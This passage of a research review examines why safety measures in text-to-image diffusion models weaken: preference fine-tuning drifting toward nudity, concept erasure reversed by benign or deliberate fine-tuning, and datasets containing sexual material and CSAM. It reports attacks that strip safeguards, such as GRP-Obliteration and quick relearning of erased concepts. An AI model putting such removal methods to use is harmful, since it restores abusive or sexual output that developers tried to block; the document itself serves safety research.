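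- D compares the two changes. It is negative if the model has improved more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one.
- k sets how quickly the loss levels off as D falls. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), k is the product of β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. A higher k keeps the model closer to the reference.

No term describes the content of the pictures. The loss depends only on which of the two the annotator chose.

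### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "a woman on a beach". One picture shows her in a bikini and the other in a summer dress. The annotator picks the bikini picture, perhaps only because its colours are better. The table gives invented errors for the reference model and for the model after some training.

| Picture | Reference error | Model error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
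| Dress (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

This gives D = −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. With k = 50, the loss is −log σ(1.5) = −log 0.82 = 0.20. Before training, the model and the reference were identical, so D was 0 and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.69. Training has reduced the loss by making the bikini picture more likely and the dress picture less likely. This pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ(k·D), which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18.

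If the annotator had chosen the dress, D for the same model would be +0.03 and the loss would be 1.70. Training would then push the model back towards the dress. Safety methods based on DPO rely on this effect by always labelling the safe picture as preferred.

The loss would also be 0.20 if the error on the bikini picture stayed at 0.20 and the error on the dress picture rose to 0.23. A model can therefore reduce the loss by getting worse at modest pictures, without getting better at revealing ones. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a small experiment with points on a plane instead of pictures. The objective that corresponds to Diffusion-DPO pushed the model away from the rejected points so strongly that it also moved away from the preferred ones.

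A single pair of pictures has little effect on a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs. The model will drift towards nudity only if the preferred pictures are more revealing, on average, than the rejected ones.

### How much an unprotected model drifted

Li and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They developed Diffusion-KTO, a fine-tuning method that needs only a like or dislike for each picture instead of a choice between two, and used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of choices made by users of a web application. They counted a picture as liked if someone had preferred it at least once, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked pictures. Because the dataset is known to contain sexual material, they ran an NSFW classifier on pictures from the original model, their fine-tuned model and a published Diffusion-DPO model trained on the same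 preferences.

| Test prompts | Original model | After Diffusion-KTO | After Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| HPSv2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Li and colleagues call the increase marginal. It is at most 1.4 points, but relative to the original rates it is between 23% and 32%. The prompts affected the rate far more than the training did, since the original model's rate was over four times as high on Pick-a-Pic prompts as on the milder HPSv2 prompts.

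The paper doesn't give the number of images in this test, but its other tests on Pick-a-Pic prompts used 2,500 per model. With 2,500 images, the margin of error for a difference between two models would be about 1.2 points, so the one-point rise after Diffusion-KTO could be due to chance. Still, the rate rose after both methods on both sets of prompts, so a small real increase is more likely than none.

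The training changed the pictures noticeably. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's pictures to the original model's 75% of the time. A model can therefore become much more popular with users while its NSFW rate barely changes.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had no erased concepts, so these figures show a drift in ordinary behaviour, not the loss of a safeguard. We also can't tell from them how much of the drift came from the preference loss and how much from the data. Li and colleagues trained another version only to imitate the preferred pictures, but report no NSFW rate for it.

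### Pick-a-Pic, PickScore and HPSv2

The data probably explain much of the drift. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) presents more than half a million examples, each with a user's prompt, the generated images and the user's choice. It also introduces PickScore, a reward model that predicts these choices. *Pick-a-Pic* warns that some prompts and images may contain NSFW content that could bias the data.

A rival reward model, HPSv2, is based on the Human Preference Dataset v2, which has 798,000 choices between pairs drawn from 434,000 images. Many of the dataset's prompts also came from users of image models, but a language model cleaned them, which reduced the sexual content. Pick-a-Pic's creators instead removed users who generated NSFW images or judged too fast. Many sexual prompts remained, according to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi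 and colleagues, 2024).

Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL to score highly on either PickScore or HPSv2. They saw more NSFW images after training with PickScore, even when the prompts weren't sexual. Both versions used training prompts from Pick-a-Pic, so the difference must come mainly from the reward models. However, they report this only as an observation in an appendix, without a rate or a count. They also found the PickScore images more attractive, so a developer who compares the two on looks alone has a reason to choose PickScore, even though it led to more NSFW images.

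*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study, Concept2Concept, also found CSAM in Pick-a-Pic. Such material had also turned up in LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, but Pick-a-Pic consists of generated images, so its abusive pictures came from image models. The finding shows that moderating users had failed to keep out even the most serious illegal content. It doesn't show that models trained on the preferences produce CSAM, and the paper doesn't give the number of such images.

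Researchers have kept using the dataset partly because others had already used it. Li and colleagues chose it for its size and for a fair comparison with related work. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) gives the same reason for training on it, but its human study used prompts from the rival dataset to spare participants inappropriate content. The paper recommends that future projects filter sexual material out of preference data and promises a safety filter for its own release.

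### What the reward-model audit measured

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured how much optimising images for a reward model's score makes them more sexual. They used three fast image generators and prompts that name a person's race and gender but nothing sexual, such as a photo of a Black woman holding a phone. For each prompt they generated a picture, then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the picture's score, without changing the generator's weights. A classifier rated the pictures before and after as neutral or as low, medium or high in sexual content, and anything above neutral counted as NSFW.

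PickScore increased the NSFW rate more than any other reward model. The rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The worst combination of reward model and generator raised it by 25 points. The share of visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In example pictures, people lose clothes and take up sexualised poses as the score rises, although the prompt stays the same.

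Asking annotators about harm doesn't fully fix the problem. Annotators for another reward model, ImageReward, rated each picture's harmlessness as well as its quality, but optimising for ImageReward's score still raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men on one of the three generators.

The audit is good evidence of which direction PickScore pushes. The observation by Jena and colleagues suggests that training with PickScore as the reward pushes the weights the same way.

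The size of the effect doesn't carry over to training. Changing the noise tailors each picture, while training has to find one set of weights for every prompt, often with a penalty for moving away from the reference. Both differences could make the audit's increase larger than that from training. But training can also teach the generator new content, which changing the noise can't do. The audit also counted mildly suggestive pictures and used only prompts about people, which helps explain why its increases are much larger than the 0.3 to 1.4 points Li and colleagues measured. Because the weights never changed, the audit can't show whether training would remove a safeguard.

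### Preference training that adds safety

A reward can also discourage nudity. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) gave an early demonstration, using an NSFW classifier as the reward model. For the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits. After training, it drew swimsuits laid flat with nobody in them.

Later methods cover many kinds of harm. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, uses the Diffusion-DPO loss. To build the training data, a language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts and rewrote each prompt as a similar but harmless scene, and an image model drew both versions. For the harmful prompt, training treats the harmless picture as preferred and the harmful one as rejected, so the model learns to ignore the harmful part of the request. The harmless prompt gets the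 same ranking, which preserves the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions.

When Liu and colleagues used a plain black image as the preferred picture, 21% of test pictures were still unsafe, compared with 7% when they used a similar harmless scene, as in their normal method. They trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories, such as violence and sexual content, then combined the seven LoRAs into one.

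SC-DPO, by Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, weighs attractiveness against harm. It ranks each pair by

R = PickScore − λ·C

where C is the harm predicted by a second model and λ, set to 0.15, is the weight of harm. Suppose a revealing picture has a PickScore of 21.0 and a harm of 4, and a modest one has a PickScore of 20.6 and a harm of 0. PickScore alone favours the revealing picture. With the correction it gets 21.0 − 0.6 = 20.4, so the modest picture wins. Diffusion-DPO then trains on the corrected ranking. SC-DPO can therefore use PickScore despite its bias, as long as the harm model recognises the problem.

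*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, the method that scores groups of newly generated pictures. It bases the reward on HPSv2, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt. If the prompt is unsafe, the program first shifts the prompt's encoding in a direction calculated from examples of safe and unsafe text. A picture then gets a high reward if it matches a safer version of the request.

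All three methods greatly reduced unsafe output in their developers' own tests:

| Method | Model | Test prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | 36% | 11% |
| AlignGuard | Stable Diffusion XL | I2P | 31% | 8% |
| SC-DPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual prompts from I2P | 31.9% | 4.4% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 48.9% | 18.1% |

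The rows can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different prompts and detectors. When teams compared methods under the same conditions, preference fine-tuning sometimes had only a small advantage over concept erasure. Ruan and colleagues measured 4.4% for SC-DPO, 4.7% for the erasure method RECE and 10.5% for AlignGuard.

The averages also hide some failures. SC-DPO nearly doubled the rate of unsafe pictures for prompts about illegal activity, from 10.2% to 19.8%. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few examples of illegal activity.

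SafeDiffusion-R1's summary combines the best results of two versions. The main version reduced the share of inappropriate pictures to 18.1% and the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 646 to 31. A stricter version lowered that number to 15 but left 33.4% of pictures inappropriate. The main version also followed complex prompts correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original model. Part of this gain probably comes from training on similar prompts, because a version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.1%.

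### What happens to safety training afterwards

The developers' tests of these methods mostly used hostile prompts. AlignGuard reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's rate of unsafe pictures from 67% to 12% on prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack. SC-DPO reduced the rate from 40.0% to 5.5% against one attack, but only from 75.4% to 30.2% against another. Another test ran SafeDiffusion-R1 with nine different programs for carrying out the denoising steps, and the protection held with all of them. None of these tests involved further training.

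Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers merge AlignGuard's LoRA into the weights before releasing a model, because a user could simply unload a separate LoRA. They say that merging makes the safety training hard to reverse without retraining. But fine-tuning is retraining, and in Kim and colleagues' tests with Pokémon pictures, the loss of safety was largest when both the erasure and the later fine-tuning used LoRA. AlignGuard may not have the same weakness, since it uses a different loss function, but its resistance to hostile prompts doesn't rule it out.

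AlignGuard has been deliberately tested in this way once, in *GRP-Obliteration* (2026). Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft tried to remove the safety training from a Stable Diffusion 2.1 model that had been treated with AlignGuard. Harmful outputs on sexual test prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, and the effect spread more weakly to other types of harm.

The starting rate of 56% is much higher than Liu and colleagues measured after AlignGuard on the same version of Stable Diffusion, where between 12% and 17% of pictures were unsafe, depending on the prompts. Kumar and colleagues also found that much nudity remained, with NudeNet detecting 425 exposed body parts in pictures from the AlignGuard version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some of the safety training that looks fragile may therefore have been incomplete from the start. Even so, a rise of more than 30 points shows that a determined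 person can remove much of the protection that was there.

Ordinary preference fine-tuning has a different aim, and its effect on erased concepts is less clear. Li et al., Jena et al., and Abdel Magid et al. all worked with models that had no erased concepts. The SPQR benchmark tests models with erased concepts, but only with supervised fine-tuning. These studies do not show whether a developer who tunes an erased model for more attractive pictures would bring nudity back.

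Theory gives some idea of what to expect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the result of training that balances reward against distance from the reference:

p(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If nude pictures score higher than all others by a fixed amount g, training multiplies the odds of a nude picture by exp(g/β). Suppose an unprotected model draws nudes for 1% of ordinary prompts. Training would raise that share to 2.7% if g equals β, and to 17% if g is three times β. If erasure had first lowered the share to 0.1%, training with g three times β would raise it to 2% instead of 17%, but that is still twice the unprotected model's share before tuning. With no penalty, as Jena and colleagues prove, the model would end up producing only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt.

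The formula also implies that a model that never draws nudes would never start, however high the reward for drawing them. Real models are less predictable because all prompts share the same weights. In the supervised experiments, training on Pokémon brought some nudity back, although nothing in the data encouraged it. Preference fine-tuning could accidentally disturb safety training in the same way, even with a neutral reward model.

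The fine-tuning method should matter too. GRPO scores only images that the model itself generates, so if an erased model rarely draws nudes, a reward model biased towards nudity has few chances to reward them. Diffusion-DPO instead trains on a fixed dataset such as Pick-a-Pic, which can include the kind of images that erasure was meant to suppress, some of them labelled as preferred.

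## Why suppressed content returns

A model that draws more nudity after training on Pokémon pictures can't have learned it from them, because they contain no naked people. The main explanation is that erasure mostly redirects a prompt, while the weights still encode how to draw the concept. A small further change to the weights can then reconnect the prompt to the concept.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes suppressing a concept from removing it. A model with a suppressed concept can still draw it but avoids doing so when a prompt names it, whereas a model with the concept removed is unlikely to produce it from any input. ESD, the method used in most of the fine-tuning experiments, is a clear case of suppression.

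### The training target of Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted to make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the unwanted concept c:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c|x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), which a diffusion model can express through its own noise predictions. Let ε(x) be the original model's prediction for a noisy picture x with an empty prompt, and ε(x, c) its prediction when the prompt names the concept. The new model should then predict

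target = ε(x) − η·[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt normally pulls the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. Training minimises the squared error between the new model's prediction and this target, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out:

L = E ‖ε_new(x, c) − target‖²

A frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions, so the method needs no pictures of the concept. The method uses what the model has learned about nudity to steer its outputs away from nudity, and nothing in the loss requires removing what it learned.

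ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and ESD-u changes the other layers of the denoiser. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They also claimed that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but the later fine-tuning experiments contradict this.

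### An example with one weight

Suppose the denoiser has a single trainable weight w. Its prediction for a prompt is the empty-prompt prediction plus w·a, where a measures how strongly the prompt is associated with the features of a naked body. A prompt for nudity has a = 1, and the original model has w = 1. With η = 1, the ESD target is the empty-prompt prediction minus 1, so erasure changes w from 1 to −1.

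A user now fine-tunes this model on photographs of clothed people at the beach. Clothed and naked bodies share many features, so these prompts have a = 0.5. The original model already handled them correctly with w = 1, and the loss is therefore

L = (0.5·w − 0.5)²

The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is 0.5·(w − 1). With a learning rate of 0.2, each step closes a tenth of the gap between w, which starts at −1, and 1. After 7 steps w is just above 0, and a prompt for nudity no longer steers the model away from it. After 20 steps w is 0.76, and most of the original behaviour is back. The training only repairs the damage that erasure did to pictures of clothed people, but it also brings back nudity because the same weight controls both.

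Training on less related pictures raises w more slowly. If a is 0.1, each step closes only 0.4% of the remaining gap. After 20 steps w is still −0.85, and it takes about 173 steps to reach 0.

A real model has hundreds of millions of weights and could fit the beach photographs by changing weights other than the ones in this example. The example shows how a harmless update can cancel the safety change, but not that it always will.

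### How much ability remains after erasure

Lu and colleagues looked for erased objects and artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing the erased models' weights. In one test, textual inversion, they searched for an artificial word that makes the erased model draw the concept. In another, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

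| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Picture started by original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

Models edited with UCE or either version of ESD kept much of their ability to draw the erased concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept, came closest to removing it but also damaged unrelated concepts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) also suggests that erased concepts remain in the model. It worked backwards from pictures of these concepts to starting noise that reproduces them, and found that the edited models still assign such pictures a plausible likelihood.

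In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD or UCE to erase ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to bring each object back with short fine-tuning, either by training on a few pictures of it or by reversing the ESD objective. The percentages show how often a classifier recognised the object.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After training on pictures | After reversed ESD |
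|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Liu and Zhang report 59.0% in their text for UCE after reversed ESD, but the scores for the ten objects average 48.8%. Both ways of restoring an object took under seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. However, they timed the restoration of cassette players, which the classifier recognised in only 7% of the original model's pictures, so there was little ability to restore.

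These results show that erasure is easy to reverse on purpose. They are weaker evidence that the erased model still had the ability, because Liu and Zhang had no comparison model that had never been trained on the objects. Such a model could also learn to generate parachutes from pictures of them. Their tests with five artists' styles suggest that the models learned something new. After ESD and then training on pictures, the average similarity to the named style was 0.67, three times the original model's 0.22. The reversed objective needs no pictures, but the published formula doesn't make clear whether its target comes from the erased model or the original. If it comes from the original, the training may partly copy the ability back.

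### Erased celebrities, characters and objects

A better test uses fine-tuning pictures that don't show the erased concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, did this with seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and repeated most of the tasks with three of them on version 2.1. They set four tasks:

- **Celebrities:** they erased 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten others.
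- **Character:** they erased Iron Man, then fine-tuned on other fictional characters.
- **Objects:** they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on other things, such as roses and lobsters.
- **Unsafe content:** they erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, then fine-tuned on pictures from I2P prompts that a classifier had never flagged.

Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps and used LoRA, except for UCE, where it changed all the weights. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared in version 1.4 before and after fine-tuning.

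| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 36% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| Scissorhands | 8% → 89% | 0% → 13% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 0% → 10% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
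| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

How much suppressed content returned depended heavily on the erasure method. ESD, SDD, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn erase by training, and fine-tuning often reversed their erasure almost completely. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, and fine-tuning hardly affected it. MACE combines the two approaches, and its results were in between. SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to generate any usable pictures.

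UCE had barely reduced unsafe content in the first place, so its stability is less useful for safety than it looks. On version 2.1, unsafe output rose from 65% to 72% with UCE and from 16% to 78% with ESD.

Suriyakumar and colleagues call the fine-tuning pictures unrelated, but they come from the same domain as the erased concept. The pictures show celebrities when celebrities were erased and characters when characters were erased, so the experiment can't show the effect of truly unrelated pictures. After MACE erased ten celebrities, just 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought some of them back.

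With ESD, concepts also returned more strongly when the team had erased more of them at once. The other six methods showed no such trend. For fewer than 1% of prompts, a fine-tuned model drew an erased object that wasn't in the prompt, such as a car when the prompt was for an aeroplane.

### A theorem about a simplified model

To explain these results, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a denoiser that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix W. Erasure sets W to zero in the directions that represent the concept. They proved a lower bound on the gradient that fine-tuning produces in those directions:

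gradient ≥ 2·√(1 − α)·√γ

Here α is close to 1 for an almost clean picture and close to 0 for almost pure noise. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the erased directions overlap with those that the new data would change. If α is 0.75 and γ is 0.04, the gradient is at least 2 · 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.2. The team concludes that if there is any overlap, some of the erased content will inevitably return. Another bound implies that W can change most in directions where the new pictures vary little, because the loss is flatter there.

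The bound is weaker evidence for the role of overlap than this conclusion suggests. A direct calculation for the same model gives a gradient of exactly 2·√(1 − α) in each erased direction, whatever the new pictures show, because the noise has components in every direction and the denoiser has to predict it in the erased ones too. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training tends to undo this kind of edit. Evidence that overlap matters has to come from experiments. Suriyakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis may not extend to real, nonlinear models.

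### Subtracting the fine-tuning from the original model

Kim and colleagues tested what fine-tuning had learned by adding and subtracting LoRAs. They used one LoRA, the safety LoRA, to erase nudity, then trained a second on Pokémon pictures with the first attached. Next, they subtracted each LoRA separately from the original, unprotected model, which normally draws some nudity. Subtracting the safety LoRA made the model draw nudity even for a mild prompt, while subtracting the Pokémon LoRA reduced nudity even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The Pokémon LoRA had apparently learned the reverse of the safety change along with the cartoon style.

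The team illustrates the subtraction only with selected pictures, but reports percentages for a related test. They trained two LoRAs on five pictures of sneakers, one with the safety LoRA attached and one without it, then added each to the original model. The one-weight example predicts the direction of all four results. There, erasure changes w by −2, and 20 steps of fine-tuning then change it by +1.76. Without the erasure, fine-tuning leaves w unchanged because the original model already fits the pictures.

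| Test on the original model | w in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the safety LoRA | 1 + 2 = 3 | Nudity even from a mild prompt |
| Subtract the Pokémon LoRA | 1 − 1.76 = −0.76 | Less nudity, even from an explicit prompt |
| Add the sneaker LoRA trained with the safety LoRA | 1 + 1.76 = 2.76 | 62% harmful pictures |
| Add the sneaker LoRA trained without it | 1 + 0 = 1 | 32% harmful pictures |

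### Rival explanations

Relearning from scratch can't explain why suppressed content returns after harmless fine-tuning. The clearest evidence comes from the celebrity task. After fine-tuning on 250 pictures of ten people, the share of erased celebrities who were recognisable rose from 14% to 95% in the model erased with ESD. Those pictures can't have taught the model the faces of 100 other people.

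In ordinary forgetting, new training gradually overwrites the safety change, as it might overwrite anything else. The sneaker test best distinguishes this from learned reversal. When added to a model without safety training, the LoRA trained with the safety change in place produced almost twice as many harmful pictures as the LoRA trained without it. If fine-tuning had only scrambled the safety change, the first LoRA should have had no particular effect on that model. This is one test with five training pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

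*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) provides independent support from small artificial networks. It compared how erasure moved the weights with how later training on unrelated data moved them. Both movements were consistently along the same line, which random drift doesn't explain well.

That result also fits a return towards the original weights, which Kim and colleagues suspected because nudity came back before the cartoon style. But they inferred this from the pictures and the LoRA tests, and did not measure how close the weights came to their original values. Distance alone is probably a poor guide, because *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that resistance to relearning in language models depends on which weights erasure changes as well as how far they move. A partial reversal in the weights that matter for the concept is therefore more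 likely than a general return to the original model.

How strongly fine-tuning restores an erased concept depends partly on how similar the new data is to that concept. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested what kind of similarity matters. They took a model from which golf balls had been erased and trained it further to protect the erasure, using reference concepts to decide which directions that training should avoid. Without this extra training, golf balls returned at the first of ten checkpoints. They returned at the second when the reference concepts were other sports balls, and at the fourth when they were objects that look similar, such as pearls and eggs. Visual similarity apparently matters more than shared category, although this comparison covers only one object. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking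 Benign Relearning*, found a parallel in language models, where data with similar sentence structure restored forgotten information more reliably than data on the same topic.

A concept may not return after fine-tuning even if the model can still draw it. Textual inversion recovered the concepts UCE had erased in 71% of pictures, but harmless fine-tuning hardly brought the celebrities back. This is likely because UCE cuts the link between a particular name and a face, and training on pictures of other people does little to restore it. Aladawi and colleagues saw a similar contrast with Van Gogh's style, which returned after fine-tuning if it had been erased with ESD-u but not with ESD-x. Erasure that cuts the link to a name survives harmless fine-tuning best, but it is poorly suited to nudity, which has no single name.

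## Leaving sexual content out of the training data

A model can still draw what erasure suppresses, so some developers also keep sexual pictures out of the training data. A model that was never trained on nudity has no hidden ability to draw it, so fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures shouldn't make it produce nudes. But filters miss some sexual pictures, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on more. The available experiments suggest that filtering does little against such deliberate fine-tuning.

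### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

The best-known attempt is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI published in November 2022. The developers started from LAION-5B, a public index of 5.8 billion web images and their captions. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, they took a subset of attractive pictures and removed adult content with a detector from LAION, the nonprofit behind the index. The detector estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. A model card in Microsoft's catalogue, for a variant of 2.0, gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. LAION (2024) later chose a much looser cut-off of 0.45 to remove most sexual pictures from its own dataset.

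The strict setting also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better at architecture, interiors and wildlife, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further, and it reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1. The looser filter may not explain all of the improvement, because version 2.1 also had more data and more training.

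Many users were angry about 2.0, and Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* reported accusations of censorship. The filter caused only some of the complaints; users also found it harder to imitate particular artists or draw celebrities, which Fortune (2022) attributed to changes in how the model encodes data.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, answered critics of the filter by pointing out that they could fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves. He also said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. One community project had already announced plans to raise money for unrestricted models.

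Others kept using the older version. An article in the AI Incident Database cites researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who found that version 1.5 remained popular for explicit images after "widespread dissatisfaction" with 2.0. Filtering the data for a new model doesn't affect older models that people have already downloaded.

Models trained on filtered data could still generate some nudity. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which Stable Diffusion 2 models produced sexually explicit pictures. The version 2.1 model in Microsoft's AlignGuard experiment had safety training as well as filtered data, but it still produced much harmful output before the attack.

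### Abuse images in LAION-5B

According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers believed until 2023 that image models produced abusive pictures of children only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. Then *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B itself contained CSAM. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more suspected images. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

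Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that some of the material came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. It explains that a dataset like LAION-5B is hard to clean because it consists of links. Each user downloads the pictures separately, and no central authority holds them all.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It checked the index against 16.2 million fingerprints from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, along with Stanford's list, and removed 2,236 links. LAION estimates that more than half of these no longer worked. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the improvements.

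LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, but the check would have missed any abuse images that weren't on its partners' lists, and Stanford's count of suspected images was higher. LAION concludes that automatic filters alone aren't reliable enough, and recommends that anyone who collects web images also use the lists from child protection organisations.

Re-LAION-5B comes in two editions. The stricter one aims to remove most sexual pictures by also leaving out those that score above 0.95 on the adult-content detector and have suspicious words in their captions. It leaves out 176 million entries, or about 3% of the original dataset. Nearly all the known abuse images had scored above 0.95, so the much stricter filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would probably have caught most of them. The cleaned dataset can't change models already trained on the old one.

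### Why some propose separating children from sexual content

Removing known abuse images from the training data isn't enough, because image models can combine things that never appeared together in it. A model trained on separate pictures of sheep and surfboards can draw a sheep on a surfboard, and one trained on adult nudity and pictures of children may be able to combine those too. Mostaque gave this as his reason for filtering Stable Diffusion 2.0, telling users that an open model had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW".

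The child-safety nonprofit Thorn later made a similar recommendation in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which asks developers of open models to do their best to keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. Thorn rates the expected benefit as significant and predicts that separating the two will hinder misuse both before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow Thorn's recommendations, according to Creţu and colleagues.

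Progress since then is hard to judge. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that several companies had filtered training datasets for abuse material, but that more of them needed measures against harmful combinations. The report relies partly on information that the companies supplied and Thorn did not verify.

A developer who wants to separate the two concepts can remove sexual content from the training data, as Stability AI did, remove children, or remove people altogether. Creţu and colleagues mention that the developers of an earlier model, GLIDE, tried the last option and could not get it to draw people from any prompt. Few users would want such a limited model.

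### Training models without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering images of children out of training data because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Their results therefore apply only indirectly to filters for sexual content.

They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. On one test set, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. If 7% of the pictures in a dataset of two billion show children, a filter with that detection rate would miss about 8.5 million of them.

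The team then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and the other with 34.3 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on the full set and another on a filtered copy, and kept everything else the same. They used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, partly because it is popular with people who make abusive images. They estimated that the filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one.

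The experiment used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, because testing for CSAM itself would have been illegal and unethical. The filter removes the concept "child", and "wearing glasses" replaces sexual content as the second concept. Human raters judged whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

The main measure is the number of attempts a user needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

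P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues report the smallest n for which P reaches 95%. For example, if r is 0.23, 12 attempts are enough, because 0.77¹² is about 0.04. The table also shows how much older the children looked than those from the unfiltered model, after adjusting for differences in style and quality.

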